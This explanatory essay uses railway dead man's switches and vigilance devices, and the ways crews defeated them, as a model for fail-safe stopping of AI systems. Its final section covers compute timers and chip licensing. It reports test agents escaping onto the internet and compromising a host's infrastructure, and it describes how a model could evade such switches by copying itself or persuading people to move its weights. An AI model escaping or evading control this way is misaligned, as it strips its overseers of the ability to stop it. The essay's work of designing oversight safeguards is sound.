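# The Train Dead Man's Switch as a Model of Fail-Safe Defaults for AI

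## What a dead man's switch is and how trains use it

A dead man's switch is a control that triggers a preset response when a person stops giving a required sign of presence. In the familiar example, a train driver holds down a handle or pedal while the train is moving. If the driver faints and lets go, the power goes off and the brakes come on. Lawn mowers, treadmills and speedboats have similar switches, and the device has become a model for AI systems that fall back to a safe state when the people responsible for them are absent or inattentive.

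### One driver in the cab

The need for a dead man's switch arose with electric trains. A steam locomotive carried a fireman to feed the boiler, and he could almost always stop the train if the driver collapsed. Electric trains didn't need a fireman, so a company could save his wages by putting only a driver at the front, but then nobody was there to take over.

The American engineer Frank Sprague electrified Chicago's South Side Elevated Railroad in 1898. In his May 1899 paper *Engineering Problems in Electric Elevated and Suburban Railroading*, he explained that if an operator had an accident and let go of the controlling handle, the train lost all power at once. His description of the handle doesn't mention braking. He expected some legislature to ban trains with only one man in front unless they had a reliable way of cutting the power, and he thought it should. He also pointed out that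 this small feature might decide whether a railway had to employ several hundred extra men.

The Metropolitan District Railway in London tried a dead man's switch on two trains in 1903. When the company prepared to electrify its whole service, a Member of Parliament asked the government to insist on two motormen per train. According to Hansard (1905), the record of British parliamentary debates, the government replied on 9 March 1905 that a motorman who took his hand from the lever would cut off the current and stop the train, and that each train would also carry at least one other man who knew the controls. The next day another member raised the same worry, that no competent person would be present to take charge after an accident to the driver, and the minister referred him to the earlier answer. A year later, the government's spokesman told the Commons that he had no reason to think one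 man alone in the motor cab was a source of danger (Hansard, 1906).

### From released handle to stopped train

By 1912 the device was established enough to appear on a poster called "The Ghostly Driver". *What is the dead man's handle?*, from the magazine How It Works, describes the poster's version as a flat knob on top of the controller handle, resting on a spring so weak that the driver's hand held it down without effort. While the knob stayed down, the controller worked normally. When it rose, the current stopped and the brakes came on. *Engine Safety Device*, an early newspaper note, describes a similar design in which the handle could not leave the "off" position unless the driver pressed a small button, so the driver's hand was needed to start the train as well as to keep it going.

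Later handles work in much the same way. Pressing the handle down pushes a rod against a switch inside the controller housing. When the driver lets go, a spring lifts the rod and breaks the contact, which cuts traction power and applies the brakes. A foot pedal can do the same job. The switch stops the train whether the driver has fainted or has let go through a moment's carelessness. Volunteers who drove electric trains during one early railway strike found it easy to let the knob up by mistake, and the train then stopped with a jerk that threw people out of their seats. The pumps had to restore the air pressure before the train could start again.

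That last point follows from the way train brakes work. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R16W0242* (2018) describes the modern freight version. Compressors on the locomotive fill a pipe that runs the length of the train to about 90 pounds per square inch. Each car has its own valve and reservoir of compressed air. When the pressure in the pipe falls far enough, the valve lets air from the reservoir into the brake cylinder, which presses the brake shoes against the wheels. Restoring the pressure in the pipe releases the brakes.

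Pressure in the pipe therefore holds the brakes off. If a hose bursts or the train breaks in two, the air escapes and the brakes apply without a command. This principle is older than the dead man's handle. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that from 1889 the British Board of Trade could order passenger trains to carry "self-applying" continuous brakes. Electric railways wanted a loss of current to have the same effect. Sprague reported that his Chicago contract required the cars to brake automatically if the current failed, the train parted, or it ran onto a dead section of line. With a dead man's handle, such a system also lost its supply when the driver let go.

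This fail-safe does not work in every condition, because the valves on the cars respond only when the pressure in a properly charged pipe drops far enough and fast enough. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada tested this on a similar train while investigating the 2013 runaway at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. When leakage had lowered the pipe pressure to 21 pounds per square inch, the locomotive's automatic protection activated, but the brakes it should have triggered did not apply because too little air was left in the pipe to carry the signal.

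### The vigilance device

A driver's slumped body can hold down a handle or pedal that must stay down for the train to run, as a dead driver's did in the Waterfall accident near Sydney in 2003. A vigilance device addresses this by requiring a fresh action from the driver at intervals, instead of steady pressure, and braking the train if none comes. Americans call it an alerter, and Canadians call it a reset safety control. A check-in is any act that the equipment accepts as proof of the driver's presence.

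Usually, a timer runs and each check-in resets it. If the driver misses a check-in, a warning light comes on, then an alarm sounds. If the driver still does nothing, the system makes a penalty brake application. On a Canadian freight train, this drops the brake pipe pressure to zero and applies the brakes with full service force, but leaves the separate emergency reservoirs charged. The crew must then recharge the pipe before the train can move, so a missed check-in delays the train even if the driver was awake.

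Railways differ in what they count as a check-in. The German system, Sifa (short for *Sicherheitsfahrschaltung*, "safety driving circuit"), keeps the old pedal or button and adds a timer. In the common version, the driver holds the pedal down for up to 30 seconds and must then briefly release it. If the driver doesn't, a light comes on, then a sound plays for a few seconds, and then the train brakes to a stop. The train also brakes if the pedal stays released. Another version also measures the distance traveled since the driver's last action.

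On the Canadian device, moving the controls resets the timer, so the driver needs the reset button only when no other control needs moving. Canada has required the device on every locomotive built since 1986, after an inquiry into the Hinton collision of that year. Under the rules, the equipment must remove all pulling power and apply the brakes fully if the person operating the locomotive becomes "inattentive or incapacitated". The device detects these conditions only indirectly, by whether somebody has touched the controls.

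A yard worker who drives a locomotive by radio has no seat or pedal, so the equipment needs other signs that the worker is able to control it. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R95W0291* describes the beltpack, a remote control worn on the body, used in a Winnipeg yard in 1995. If the pack leaned more than 45 degrees from vertical for over a second, as it would if the wearer fell, an alarm sounded. The wearer then had three seconds to right it before the locomotive made an emergency stop. Workers often had to bend down between cars to couple them, so they could extend that limit to 60 seconds. A separate timer applied the brakes, after an alarm, if the controls went unused for 60 seconds. Loss of the radio link also stopped the train. On 5 November 1995, one locomotive lost contact at 9.6 miles per hour and stopped 12 seconds later. The force of that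 stop broke a cracked coupling part further back in the train.

United States federal regulations set the alerter's timing and how it resets. Section 229.140 of Title 49, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2025, covers the leading locomotive of freight and other trains outside the passenger rules if it runs faster than 25 miles per hour. The alerter must have a manual reset button and must also reset itself when the driver uses certain controls, such as the throttle, brake, horn or bell. At least three of the six listed automatic resets must be working at any time. On newer locomotives, a light must come on at least five seconds before the alarm. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the official print, dates the rule to April 2012. The rule has also applied to older locomotives since January 2017.

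The waiting period depends on speed:

*T* = 2400 ÷ *v*

Here *T* is the time in seconds before the alarm and *v* is the track speed in miles per hour. The actual setting may differ from the result by up to 10 seconds. At 60 miles per hour the driver has 40 seconds, and at 30 miles per hour 80 seconds. Wherever the formula applies, the train covers two-thirds of a mile (about 1.07 kilometres) before the alarm, because it travels *v* ÷ 3600 miles each second and the speed cancels out. Below 20 miles per hour the formula no longer applies and the wait stays at around two minutes, so a slower train travels less far.

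The alarm adds to that distance. The industry standard that the Transportation Safety Board of Canada quotes specifies a sound that grows louder for ten seconds and then stays constant for ten more. At 60 miles per hour, the train travels another third of a mile in those 20 seconds. If the driver collapses just after a check-in, the train could therefore travel a mile before the brakes begin to apply.

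If the switch's cycle lasts a fixed time, a faster train travels farther before the brakes apply. Suppose the whole cycle, including warnings, lasts 60 seconds and the train is travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, or 27.8 metres per second. The train covers about 1,670 metres (27.8 × 60) with nobody in control before it starts to slow down, and its braking distance adds to that. Halving the cycle halves the unattended distance but doubles the number of check-ins, from 60 to 120 an hour, for a driver who is not otherwise using the controls. For American passenger trains, the *Automated monitoring* section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires each railroad to set the timing of its alerter or dead man's control based on its maximum speed and signal system, and to document its reasons.

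A vigilance device limits how long a train can run after the driver stops responding, but it doesn't stop the train immediately. A simple handle or pedal acts at once, but only if the driver's hand or foot comes off it.

### A test and a preset response

All these devices have two parts. The first is a test of the human, such as whether a hand stays on a knob, a foot lifts every half minute, or a pack stays upright. The second is a response chosen in advance, which on a train is to cut the power and brake. Either part can fail on its own. The brake pipe may be nearly empty when the test detects a problem, or a dead driver's foot may hold the pedal down so that working brakes are never applied.

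The two parts also distinguish the dead man's switch from related devices. A kill switch, such as the red button beside an escalator, works only when someone activates it, so it has a response but no test. Perez recounts that in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. A kill switch depends on someone noticing the danger and acting on it, while a dead man's switch is designed on the assumption that this may not happen.

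A kill switch does have an advantage over a dead man's switch when the person in charge is present but wrong. A driver who is wide awake but misreads a signal will still pass every vigilance check. The District Railway had a separate protection for that case. According to the parliamentary answer of 1905, any train passing a signal at danger would stop automatically. A driver can also use a dead man's handle as a kill switch by letting go of it on purpose. A stop button cannot serve as a dead man's switch, because it cannot detect that nobody is there to press it.

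A watchdog timer looks more like a vigilance device, because it also acts when an expected signal fails to arrive, but it tests equipment rather than a person. A working program resets the timer at intervals. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and typically restarts the computer. Many spacecraft carry a timer that is closer still to a vigilance device, because any valid command from Earth resets it. If it expires, the craft tries to regain contact by switching to other equipment, such as a backup receiver. Voyager 2 recovered from a failed receiver in this way. The craft cannot distinguish a broken receiver from an empty control room, but engineers designed the timer with the broken receiver in mind.

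A fail-deadly system can use the same test as a train's dead man's switch, but the absence of a signal triggers a harmful action instead of a safe one. The Soviet Perimeter system, known in the West as "Dead Hand", could launch nuclear missiles automatically or semi-automatically, under certain conditions, even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. It was meant to deter such an attack, since killing the leaders would not prevent retaliation. The safety of a dead man's switch therefore depends on the response chosen. The railway version stops the train, which is usually less dangerous than letting it run without a driver.

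### Fail-safe defaults

In computer security, the principle behind that choice is called "fail-safe defaults." Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed it among their rules for designing protection in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this rule, a system should base access on permission rather than exclusion, denying any request that hasn't been explicitly permitted.

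They argued that a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse people who should get in, so they complain and someone repairs it. A fault in a mechanism that keeps people out tends to let in someone it should have stopped, which may go unnoticed for a long time. The same reasoning applies to trains. If a wire breaks in a dead man's circuit that needs current to keep the brakes off, the train stops and the crew soon knows about it. A broken wire behind an ordinary stop button may stay hidden until somebody presses the button.

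Some faults are harder to notice, even in a system built on this principle. A timer that never runs out gives no sign of trouble while the driver keeps checking in. The American alerter rule therefore requires a test before departure, in which someone lets the warning cycle expire and checks that the brakes apply.

A fail-safe default is any design in which the absence of a signal or permission leads to the safer state. Many chemical plants design their automatic shutdown systems this way, so that a loss of power or signal moves the process towards a safe condition. Perez notes that this is common industry practice, but that the technical standard does not require it.

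A default of this kind needs no machinery. The 1898 rule book of the Metropolitan Railway, another London company, included one. When a train stopped unexpectedly on the line, its rear guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, or to a signal box if he reached one sooner, and clip detonators to the rail. These small explosive charges went off under the wheels of the next train, whose driver then had to stop and go forward cautiously, looking for a further signal. If he found none, he had to treat its absence as "equal to the exhibition of a Danger Signal". He did not have to work out whether the guard was hurt, the guard's lamp had gone out, or the line was clear. Caution on a clear line lost him some time, but wrongly assuming the line was clear could have led to a collision with the train ahead.

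## How train dead man's switches fail and how drivers defeat them

A dead man's switch protects a train only if the check-ins stop when the driver stops controlling it. In several accidents, the check-ins continued or stopped too late to help. An unconscious driver's leg can hold a pedal down, a crew can weigh it down, and a drowsy driver can press a reset button without fully waking.

### Involuntary pressure

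On 31 January 2003, a four-car Tangara, a type of Sydney commuter train, left Waterfall station, south of the city, with 47 passengers, a driver at the front and a guard at the back. Nobody had yet switched on the train's data recorders, so investigators reconstructed its run from signal records. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, the train pulled out normally, then went to full power and stayed there. About 88 seconds and nearly two kilometres after leaving the station, it entered a left-hand curve at about 117 kilometres per hour. The speed limit on the curve was 60, and the train would overturn at about 110. It rolled over and hit a rock cutting, killing the driver and six passengers.

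The investigators thought it highly probable that the driver had become incapacitated, possibly by a heart problem. The Tangara's pedal should have detected this. A driver had to hold it in a middle position, and pressing too hard or too lightly would apply the brakes. Instead of using the pedal, the driver could hold a twist-grip on the power handle.

Part of the pedal's weakness was that holding it took less force than setting it. Investigators measured the pedals on this train and five others and found that a driver needed 84 to 96 newtons to set the pedal, roughly the weight of nine kilograms, but that it stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons. A driver's leg could therefore relax considerably without the brakes applying. The design specified no minimum release force.

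The driver weighed about 118 kilograms. Three police volunteers of his height and weight pretended to be unconscious in a simulator, and the investigators repeated some of the tests in the non-driving cab of a moving train. A person weighing more than 110 kilograms could hold the pedal in position with the weight of their legs alone if both feet were forward on it. One foot was enough if the legs were crossed. Wedging the knees under the desk or the shoes under a foot heater also kept the pedal set. A limp hand could sometimes hold the twist-grip too, but the volunteers could not do this reliably.

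The State Rail Authority, which ran the trains, counted the guard as a second safeguard, but a guard was little protection without the training or confidence to overrule the driver. This guard could have called the driver, rung a bell or applied the emergency brake, but he did none of these. He told the inquiry that he realised something was wrong only when the train failed to brake at the usual place, which was too late. His training had not covered how to recognise a speeding train. Speeding was also common, with 77 of 209 trains covering the approach faster than the limits allowed in the week up to the accident. Some junior guards were reluctant to challenge drivers, and this guard was probably very tired.

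The operator had known about the problem with the pedal for more than 14 years. In November 1988, an instructor wrote to the Tangara project manager that the weight of his legs held the pedal down. The manufacturer replied in 1990 that it could not reproduce the problem, then accepted in 1991 that it was theoretically possible with a driver heavier than 115 kilograms. At least three expert reports between 1992 and 1996 also called the device inadequate and urged the operator to add a vigilance device, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2004). The operator did not fit one to the Tangaras. The manufacturer's lawyers later argued that nobody could design such a pedal without limitations, and that the operator's specification had not asked for one.

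A vigilance device would have prevented this accident. A study for the judicial inquiry modelled the device already fitted to another Sydney fleet and found that it would have slowed the train to below its overturning speed. The driver's last action probably came about 70 seconds before the rollover, and the train needed to slow by only about 10 kilometres per hour to stay upright.

The NSW Ministry of Transport investigators would not call a vigilance device a completely reliable substitute or backup for the pedal, because a train on some stretches of track might reach a dangerous speed in less than 60 seconds. Only devices that adjusted to the train's speed and the driver's use of the controls could finish their cycle in under 60 seconds.

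### Deliberate defeat

On 8 February 1986, a Canadian National (CN) freight train ran past stop signals near Hinton, Alberta, and hit a passenger train on a single-track line. The collision killed 23 people, and another 71 were sent for medical treatment. The judge who led the public inquiry blamed both the freight crew's lack of alertness and CN's failure to put a better safety device in the leading locomotive (Foisy, 1986, *Commission of Inquiry, Hinton Train Collision*).

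That locomotive had a dead man's pedal. If the driver's foot came off it, a whistle sounded, and after six seconds the brakes came on. Crews routinely defeated it by resting a weight on the pedal, sometimes for an entire trip. They could also disconnect it with a valve, which had a seal to discourage tampering. When government inspectors checked 5,341 locomotives in 1985, they found that the pedal didn't work on 750, about one in seven. The seal was broken or missing on 524.

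Foisy found that employees, unions, managers and the regulator had long known about the practice, and that none had taken adequate steps to stop it. Crews did not defeat the pedal when a supervisor rode with them, so they evidently knew the practice was wrong. CN's head of operations testified that the company had tried reducing the pressure the pedal needed and supervising crews more strictly.

CN was also replacing the pedals with reset safety controls, the Canadian vigilance device, but by 1985 it had fitted them to only 459 of about 1,800 locomotives. The second locomotive on the freight train had one. CN had agreed with the drivers' union to put locomotives with more comfortable cabs in front, whichever safety device they had, so the crew drove from the one with the pedal. Foisy thought the train would have been far more likely to stop if the second locomotive had been in front.

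The inquiry could not establish whether anyone had blocked the pedal on the day of the crash. The driver's colleagues could not say what he usually did. The train ran out of control for some time without braking, which made a blocked pedal more plausible. But the driver was also seriously ill, and Foisy could not rule out a heart attack or stroke. If he had collapsed, his foot may have stayed on the pedal. Hinton is therefore strong evidence that crews routinely defeated the device, but much weaker evidence that this caused the collision.

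Drivers blocked the pedal partly because keeping a foot in the same position for hours was uncomfortable. Foisy accepted that this explained some of the blocking, but not why drivers did it for whole trips. Fatigue probably made the pedal harder to hold down. The driver had slept for at most three and a half hours before this trip. The train then climbed at full throttle for about an hour and forty minutes, at roughly 20 miles per hour, while the crew had almost nothing to do in a hot, noisy cab.

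Railway workers at CN were also under pressure to be productive. They gained standing by working very long hours and lost it by asking for rest, and the pay system rewarded long shifts. They also protected colleagues who broke rules. Foisy did not trace individual blocked pedals to these pressures, but they help to explain why so many people tolerated the practice. Unwanted stops also wasted fuel and time, because a 13,000-ton freight train takes a lot of both to get moving again.

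A 1987 federal safety assessment of the American railroad Conrail found that weighting the pedal was widespread there too, and that managers did not consistently discourage it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, cited the assessment in its *Safety Recommendation* (1989). The Board also objected that the pedal kept drivers in their seats, where they could not move around to relieve the monotony. The pedal therefore added to the boredom that made drivers less attentive.

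In Sydney, the Waterfall investigators found marks under the driver's desk in the train's rear cab that matched the stick of a red signalling flag. The stick would hold the pedal in its middle position if wedged between the pedal and the desk. The investigators found similar marks in all 29 other Tangara cars they sampled at random, and eight of those also had a gum-like substance that could stop the stick slipping. Witnesses described elastic bands and weighted objects, such as bags, on the twist-grip. Maintenance staff may have made some of the marks, but the investigators thought drivers had probably made most of them. Drivers had complained that using the system caused injuries similar to repetitive strain. The investigators found nothing to suggest that the driver in the accident had defeated the system.

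### Responses without attention

A driver can also follow the rules and still give check-ins that say little about how alert he is. At Thompsontown, Pennsylvania, on 14 January 1988, a Conrail freight train ran past a stop signal and collided with another, killing four crew members. The driver had spent about two and a half hours resting in bed or napping in roughly the previous 24 hours. He also worked irregular shifts, starting at 26 different times on 29 trips from his home terminal over the preceding 90 days.

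Donald Tepas, a sleep researcher who gave evidence to the NTSB, concluded that the driver could easily have kept the dead man's pedal down while asleep. The driver acknowledged the locomotive's signal-linked alarm by pressing and releasing another pedal, and after watching a demonstration, Tepas thought a sleeping driver could do that too. This was expert judgement rather than an experiment on sleeping drivers, but he identified a weakness in any check-in simple enough to become a reflex.

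On 9 August 1990, a Norfolk Southern freight train passed a stop signal near Sugar Valley, Georgia, at about 3:13 a.m. and hit another train, killing three people. Its alerter should have activated about 60 seconds after the driver last moved the throttle, by which time the train, averaging 27 miles per hour, would have travelled 2,376 feet. The alerter had not stopped the train, so investigators inferred that the driver had probably reset it.

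The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1991) explains how he might have done this without being alert. About ten seconds before the alarm sounded, a light flickered brightly enough for a sleeper to see it through closed eyelids. The driver was familiar with the light and how to respond to it, and touching the wiper switch would have reset the timer. In a companion letter, the NTSB (1991) cautioned that it could not be certain he had fallen asleep at the point where he should have throttled back to stop for the signal. The official cause left open whether he was asleep, distracted or inattentive.

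The same investigation noted that earlier alerters had interfered with drivers' work and that drivers had often tampered with them. The newer alerter interfered less, but a driver could reset it without conscious thought. The NTSB asked the industry to research an alerter that required a "cognitive" response, which a driver could not give by reflex. Such an alerter would test attention better, but it might also distract a driver who was already paying attention and give drivers a new reason to disable it.

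Some lapses end in an accident before the vigilance device prompts the driver. On 2 August 2017, a Melbourne tram whose driver had slept too little the night before hit another tram. The Victorian Government's *Trams 6008 and 6005 Collision Bourke Street* (2023) found that, at the tram's speed, the vigilance device would not have acted for at least 30 seconds. The Victorian Government's *Tram 6042 collision with Tram 6019 at Nicholson and Albert Streets* (2023) reports the same gap in another collision. Even at 30 kilometres per hour, a tram covers 250 metres in 30 seconds.

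A tram overturned at Sandilands junction in Croydon, south London, on 9 November 2016 after a similarly short lapse, killing seven people. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) found that the driver had needed to do very little for about 49 seconds while the tram ran through a tunnel at around 80 kilometres per hour. He braked too late, and the tram entered a curve at 73 kilometres per hour, where the limit was 20. Any speed above 49 kilometres per hour would have overturned it.

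RAIB's *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* (2017) concludes that the most likely cause was the driver's temporary loss of awareness, possibly including a microsleep (a brief, involuntary episode of sleep). He had taken the same curve at least 693 times in less than two years. The tram, like most trams and trains in the world, had no device that could reliably detect such a lapse. A vigilance device with a 60-second cycle might not have helped, because the quiet stretch lasted less than 60 seconds.

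In May 2019, a tram driver in Manchester lost awareness, and the tram ran through a stop and then past a stop signal. The driver of a second tram saw it and stopped in time. RAIB (2020) found that the first tram's safety device had not detected the lapse. The device had worked as designed, since it was meant to detect a driver who had let go of the controls.

After Sandilands, RAIB recommended research into systems that measure a driver's attention directly. Croydon's operator installed a device that shone infrared light at drivers' faces. Rail Engineer reported that the drivers' union, ASLEF, called strikes on two days because members complained of headaches, dry eyes and blurred vision. Drivers can therefore resist a stronger test of attention just as they resist an uncomfortable pedal, although the Croydon drivers objected openly instead of secretly defeating the device.

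### Why successes are hard to count

Accident reports make dead man's switches look less reliable than they are. When a driver faints and the released pedal stops the train, there is usually no crash to investigate. If a switch stopped the train in 95 of every 100 collapses, a collection of accident reports could contain only the five failures.

A few successful stops were recorded for other reasons. For example, volunteer drivers caused jolting stops during the early railway strike, and the Winnipeg locomotive stopped after it lost its radio link. Neither case involved an unconscious driver, so they show that the braking response worked, but not how often it has saved a train after its driver collapsed.

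Drivers also have reasons to keep quiet about near misses. Before Waterfall, Sydney's rail operator received about 1,000 incident reports a month, but few, if any, were voluntary reports of safety incidents it didn't already know about. In Croydon, some drivers who had braked hard for the Sandilands curve did not tell their managers, mainly because of some managers' attitudes and because they feared the consequences. A driver woken by an alerter's alarm would have much the same reason to say nothing.

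These accidents show that each kind of failure can happen, but not how common it is. Calculating a success rate would require a count of all the times drivers lost control. The Canadian inspections of 1985 covered locomotives that had not crashed, and the pedal worked on about 86 percent of them, but a crew could still put a weight on a working pedal after the inspector left.

### Train control that does not depend on the driver

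Railways also developed automatic train control, which monitors the train instead of the driver. It compares the train's speed and position with the signals and speed limits ahead, and brakes if the driver does not. It can stop a train whose driver is asleep, dead, distracted or mistaken.

To enforce a lower limit ahead, the equipment needs to know how quickly the train can slow down. The highest safe speed at any point is:

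*v* = √(*u*² + 2*ad*)

Here *u* is the limit ahead, *d* is the distance to it and *a* is the rate at which the train can slow down. Suppose the Croydon tram could slow by one metre per second every second. To slow from 78 kilometres per hour to 20, it would have had to start braking about 220 metres before the curve, while still in the tunnel. Automatic control would have applied the brakes there, whether or not the driver was awake. This calculation leaves out the time the brakes take to respond, so a real system needs an extra margin.

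Foisy thought such technology would make a collision like the one at Hinton virtually impossible. It would have detected that the freight train was speeding, was not slowing at the first warning signal, and could no longer stop at the next one. Because the command to brake would have come from outside the cab, the crew could not have bypassed it with a weight.

Older equipment that a driver could cancel gave less protection. The train that ran past the signal at Thompsontown had an automatic stop system, but the driver could keep it from braking by acknowledging its alarm. This acknowledgment was another check-in, and Tepas thought a sleeping driver could have given it.

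Railways have been slow to adopt the enforcement features. Foisy wanted them on Canada's main signalled lines by the end of 1989, but the railways missed that date. Trains continued to collide on the line where the Hinton accident happened, including in a rear-end collision at Obed in 1998 (Transportation Safety Board of Canada, *Railway Investigation Report R98C0022*) and another collision at Carvel in 2016 (Transportation Safety Board of Canada, *Railway Investigation Report R16E0051*, 2017).

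The NTSB asked the US government to require train control in 1987, and Congress passed the requirement in 2008. By the end of 2020, railroads were operating it on all of the roughly 57,500 route miles covered by the law, less than half of the national network. European railways are still installing a common system, line by line, alongside older national ones. Britain's main railways already had equipment to enforce signals and speed limits at the time of the Sandilands tram accident, but its tramways did not, and RAIB recommended automatic speed reduction at high-risk places. Coverage therefore remains uneven in 2026, and on lines without such a system, stopping at a red signal still depends on the crew, with an alerter or a dead man's pedal as the backup.

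## AI systems designed to stop when human oversight lapses

### Why not rely on a kill switch?

A kill switch for an AI system works only if somebody notices the danger, has the authority to intervene and does so in time. To find out how often that happens, Perez studied 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of reported harms. Two language models from different laboratories classified each incident separately, using definitions he had set beforehand. He removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

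In 972 of these, or about 80 percent, nobody stopped the system while it was causing harm. Perez included cases where the system was withdrawn only after the harm was complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall collided with a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days.

Institutions made most of the 241 stops. Companies and other private organisations withdrew systems in 76 cases, government agencies intervened in 58, courts intervened in 41, and infrastructure providers cut off service in 34. Only 32 stops came from a technical mechanism built into the system.

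In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have used an existing stop mechanism but did not, like the riders who walked past the escalator button. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but either the legal authority or the technology for it was missing. Usually the legal authority was missing, but for the most autonomous systems, including vehicles, robots and software agents, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

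These figures show that people seldom stop harmful AI systems, but they do not show how many of those systems a dead man's switch would have stopped. Such a switch acts only if the check-ins end, and in many of the incidents the people in charge were present and chose to carry on. American courts heard challenges to COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, and let its use continue. Officials who want to keep using such a program would renew its permission at every check-in.

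Like railway accident reports, the database probably omits cases in which a switch quietly prevented harm. The two models agreed in about 80 percent of incidents on what, if anything, stopped the system, but in only about 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed and changed five. He also classed deepfakes and similar content as cases that lacked legal authority rather than technology, a choice that strongly affects the split between those two categories.

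An incident in July 2026 shows why stopping by default could still be useful. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and ended it, but did not know who was behind it. Four days passed before OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own. A kill switch at OpenAI was of little use while nobody there knew it was needed. A test that expired unless staff renewed it would at least have had an end time, although staff who saw nothing wrong might have renewed it.

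Existing laws mostly do not require AI systems to stop when human oversight lapses. Of the 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI that Perez examined, seven contained a binding requirement for some kind of stop, and only three covered a system in operation. The European Union's AI Act, one of the three, requires a stop button or similar procedure that brings a high-risk system to "a halt in a safe state", but a person has to use it. The Korean and Vietnamese laws also depend on a company or an official deciding to act.

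### Timers and licences

The simplest dead man's switch for AI would be a mechanical timer wired into the power supply of a cluster, a large group of computers working together. An operator would check in by resetting the timer by hand. If nobody did so for, say, a week, the timer would cut power to the chips. A gentler version would leave enough equipment running to protect the model's weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model, so that the operators could restart it later. An AI system that locked its operators out just after a reset could keep running for a week at most.

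The timer controls only the machines on its own circuit, not copies elsewhere, so it cannot stop a model whose weights are public. A model that could copy itself to another site, or persuade somebody to move it, would also escape, and preventing that requires much of the control the timer was supposed to provide. One reply is that large models need so many chips that losing a single data centre would immediately weaken a service. The service could then do less work, but any surviving copy would be as capable as before.

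A highly capable system might also defeat any switch people could build, so the case for the timer is strongest for the less capable systems that come before it. Even with those systems, whoever controls the reset could misuse it. If an AI system acted to keep itself running, that person could coerce it by threatening to let the timer expire. Splitting control of the reset among several people would make this harder, because they would have to collude.

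In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposed building the switch into the chips. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling an essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data. The check-in would be a digital licence from an authoriser, which might be a national regulator or a group of countries acting under a treaty.

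To obtain a licence, a block generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key and returns the signature. If the signature is valid under a public key hardwired into the circuit, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops working, and the chip no longer computes correctly.

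Petrie chose to make chips stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection. A thief can block that signal, but cannot forge the licence the chip needs to run without having the authoriser's key.

The allowance limits the amount of computing rather than the time:

*T* = *A* ÷ *r*

Here *T* is the number of seconds the chip can run, *A* is the number of operations it is allowed and *r* is the number it performs per second. A licence that covers one day at full speed covers two days at half speed. The American alerter rule similarly gives a faster train less time before the alarm. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not halt legitimate work. A longer licence also gives a thief more use of a stolen chip.

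An old licence would not work twice, because each one matches a single random number of 128 bits. Petrie imagines a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences per block per day for five years. That makes about 3.65 trillion licences, while there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible numbers. The chance that a new number matches an old one is about 10⁻²⁶. (Petrie gives a figure ten times higher, which is still negligible.)

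Using many blocks also makes physical tampering harder. Attackers usually need to find only one flaw, but here they would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

A licence proves that the authoriser has consented, but not that anybody is watching what the chip does. If a server issued licences automatically, the chips would keep running after everyone responsible had left, much as a train kept running with a weight on the pedal. Petrie's paper does not cover how authorisers should decide. The keys are another weak point, because a thief could use them to issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would disable the chips permanently. Petrie's remedies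 include requiring several independent parties to approve each use of a key and storing backups in different places.

This is still a design rather than a product. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to regulate AI chips, describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical. Petrie acknowledges that new chips take years to design and longer to replace old ones, that the leading chip designers would have to cooperate, and that a faulty block could stop legitimate work. Operators of data centres deliberately cut off from the internet may also object to sending out even the roughly 10 kilobytes needed to request licences.

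The idea is older than these chips. Roy Sterritt and Mike Hinchey applied it to software under the name "apoptotic computing", after apoptosis, the process by which a cell destroys itself. In their approach, a program shuts itself down for good if it goes longer than its designers allow without a check-in, which is a signal to stay alive.

### Cars that test their drivers

Driver-assistance systems already in use in cars most closely resemble the train device. Tesla's Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver must supervise it and be ready to take over. For years, the car checked for this supervision mainly by sensing a slight turning force on the steering wheel. If the driver applies none for a period that varies with conditions, the car displays a warning and then sounds an alarm. If the driver still does not respond, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to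 a stop.

Some drivers fooled the sensor by hanging a weight on the wheel, just as Canadian train crews had weighted the pedal. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States because the system's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. The recall's software update made warnings more prominent and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024, after further crashes, the American road safety regulator began investigating whether the update was adequate.

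A supervisor can fail without trying to cheat. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was streaming a television show. Htin attributes this to "vigilance decrement", the decline in people's ability to notice problems when they passively monitor a system that usually works. The better the automation performs, the less the supervisor has to do and the more likely they are to miss the rare failure.

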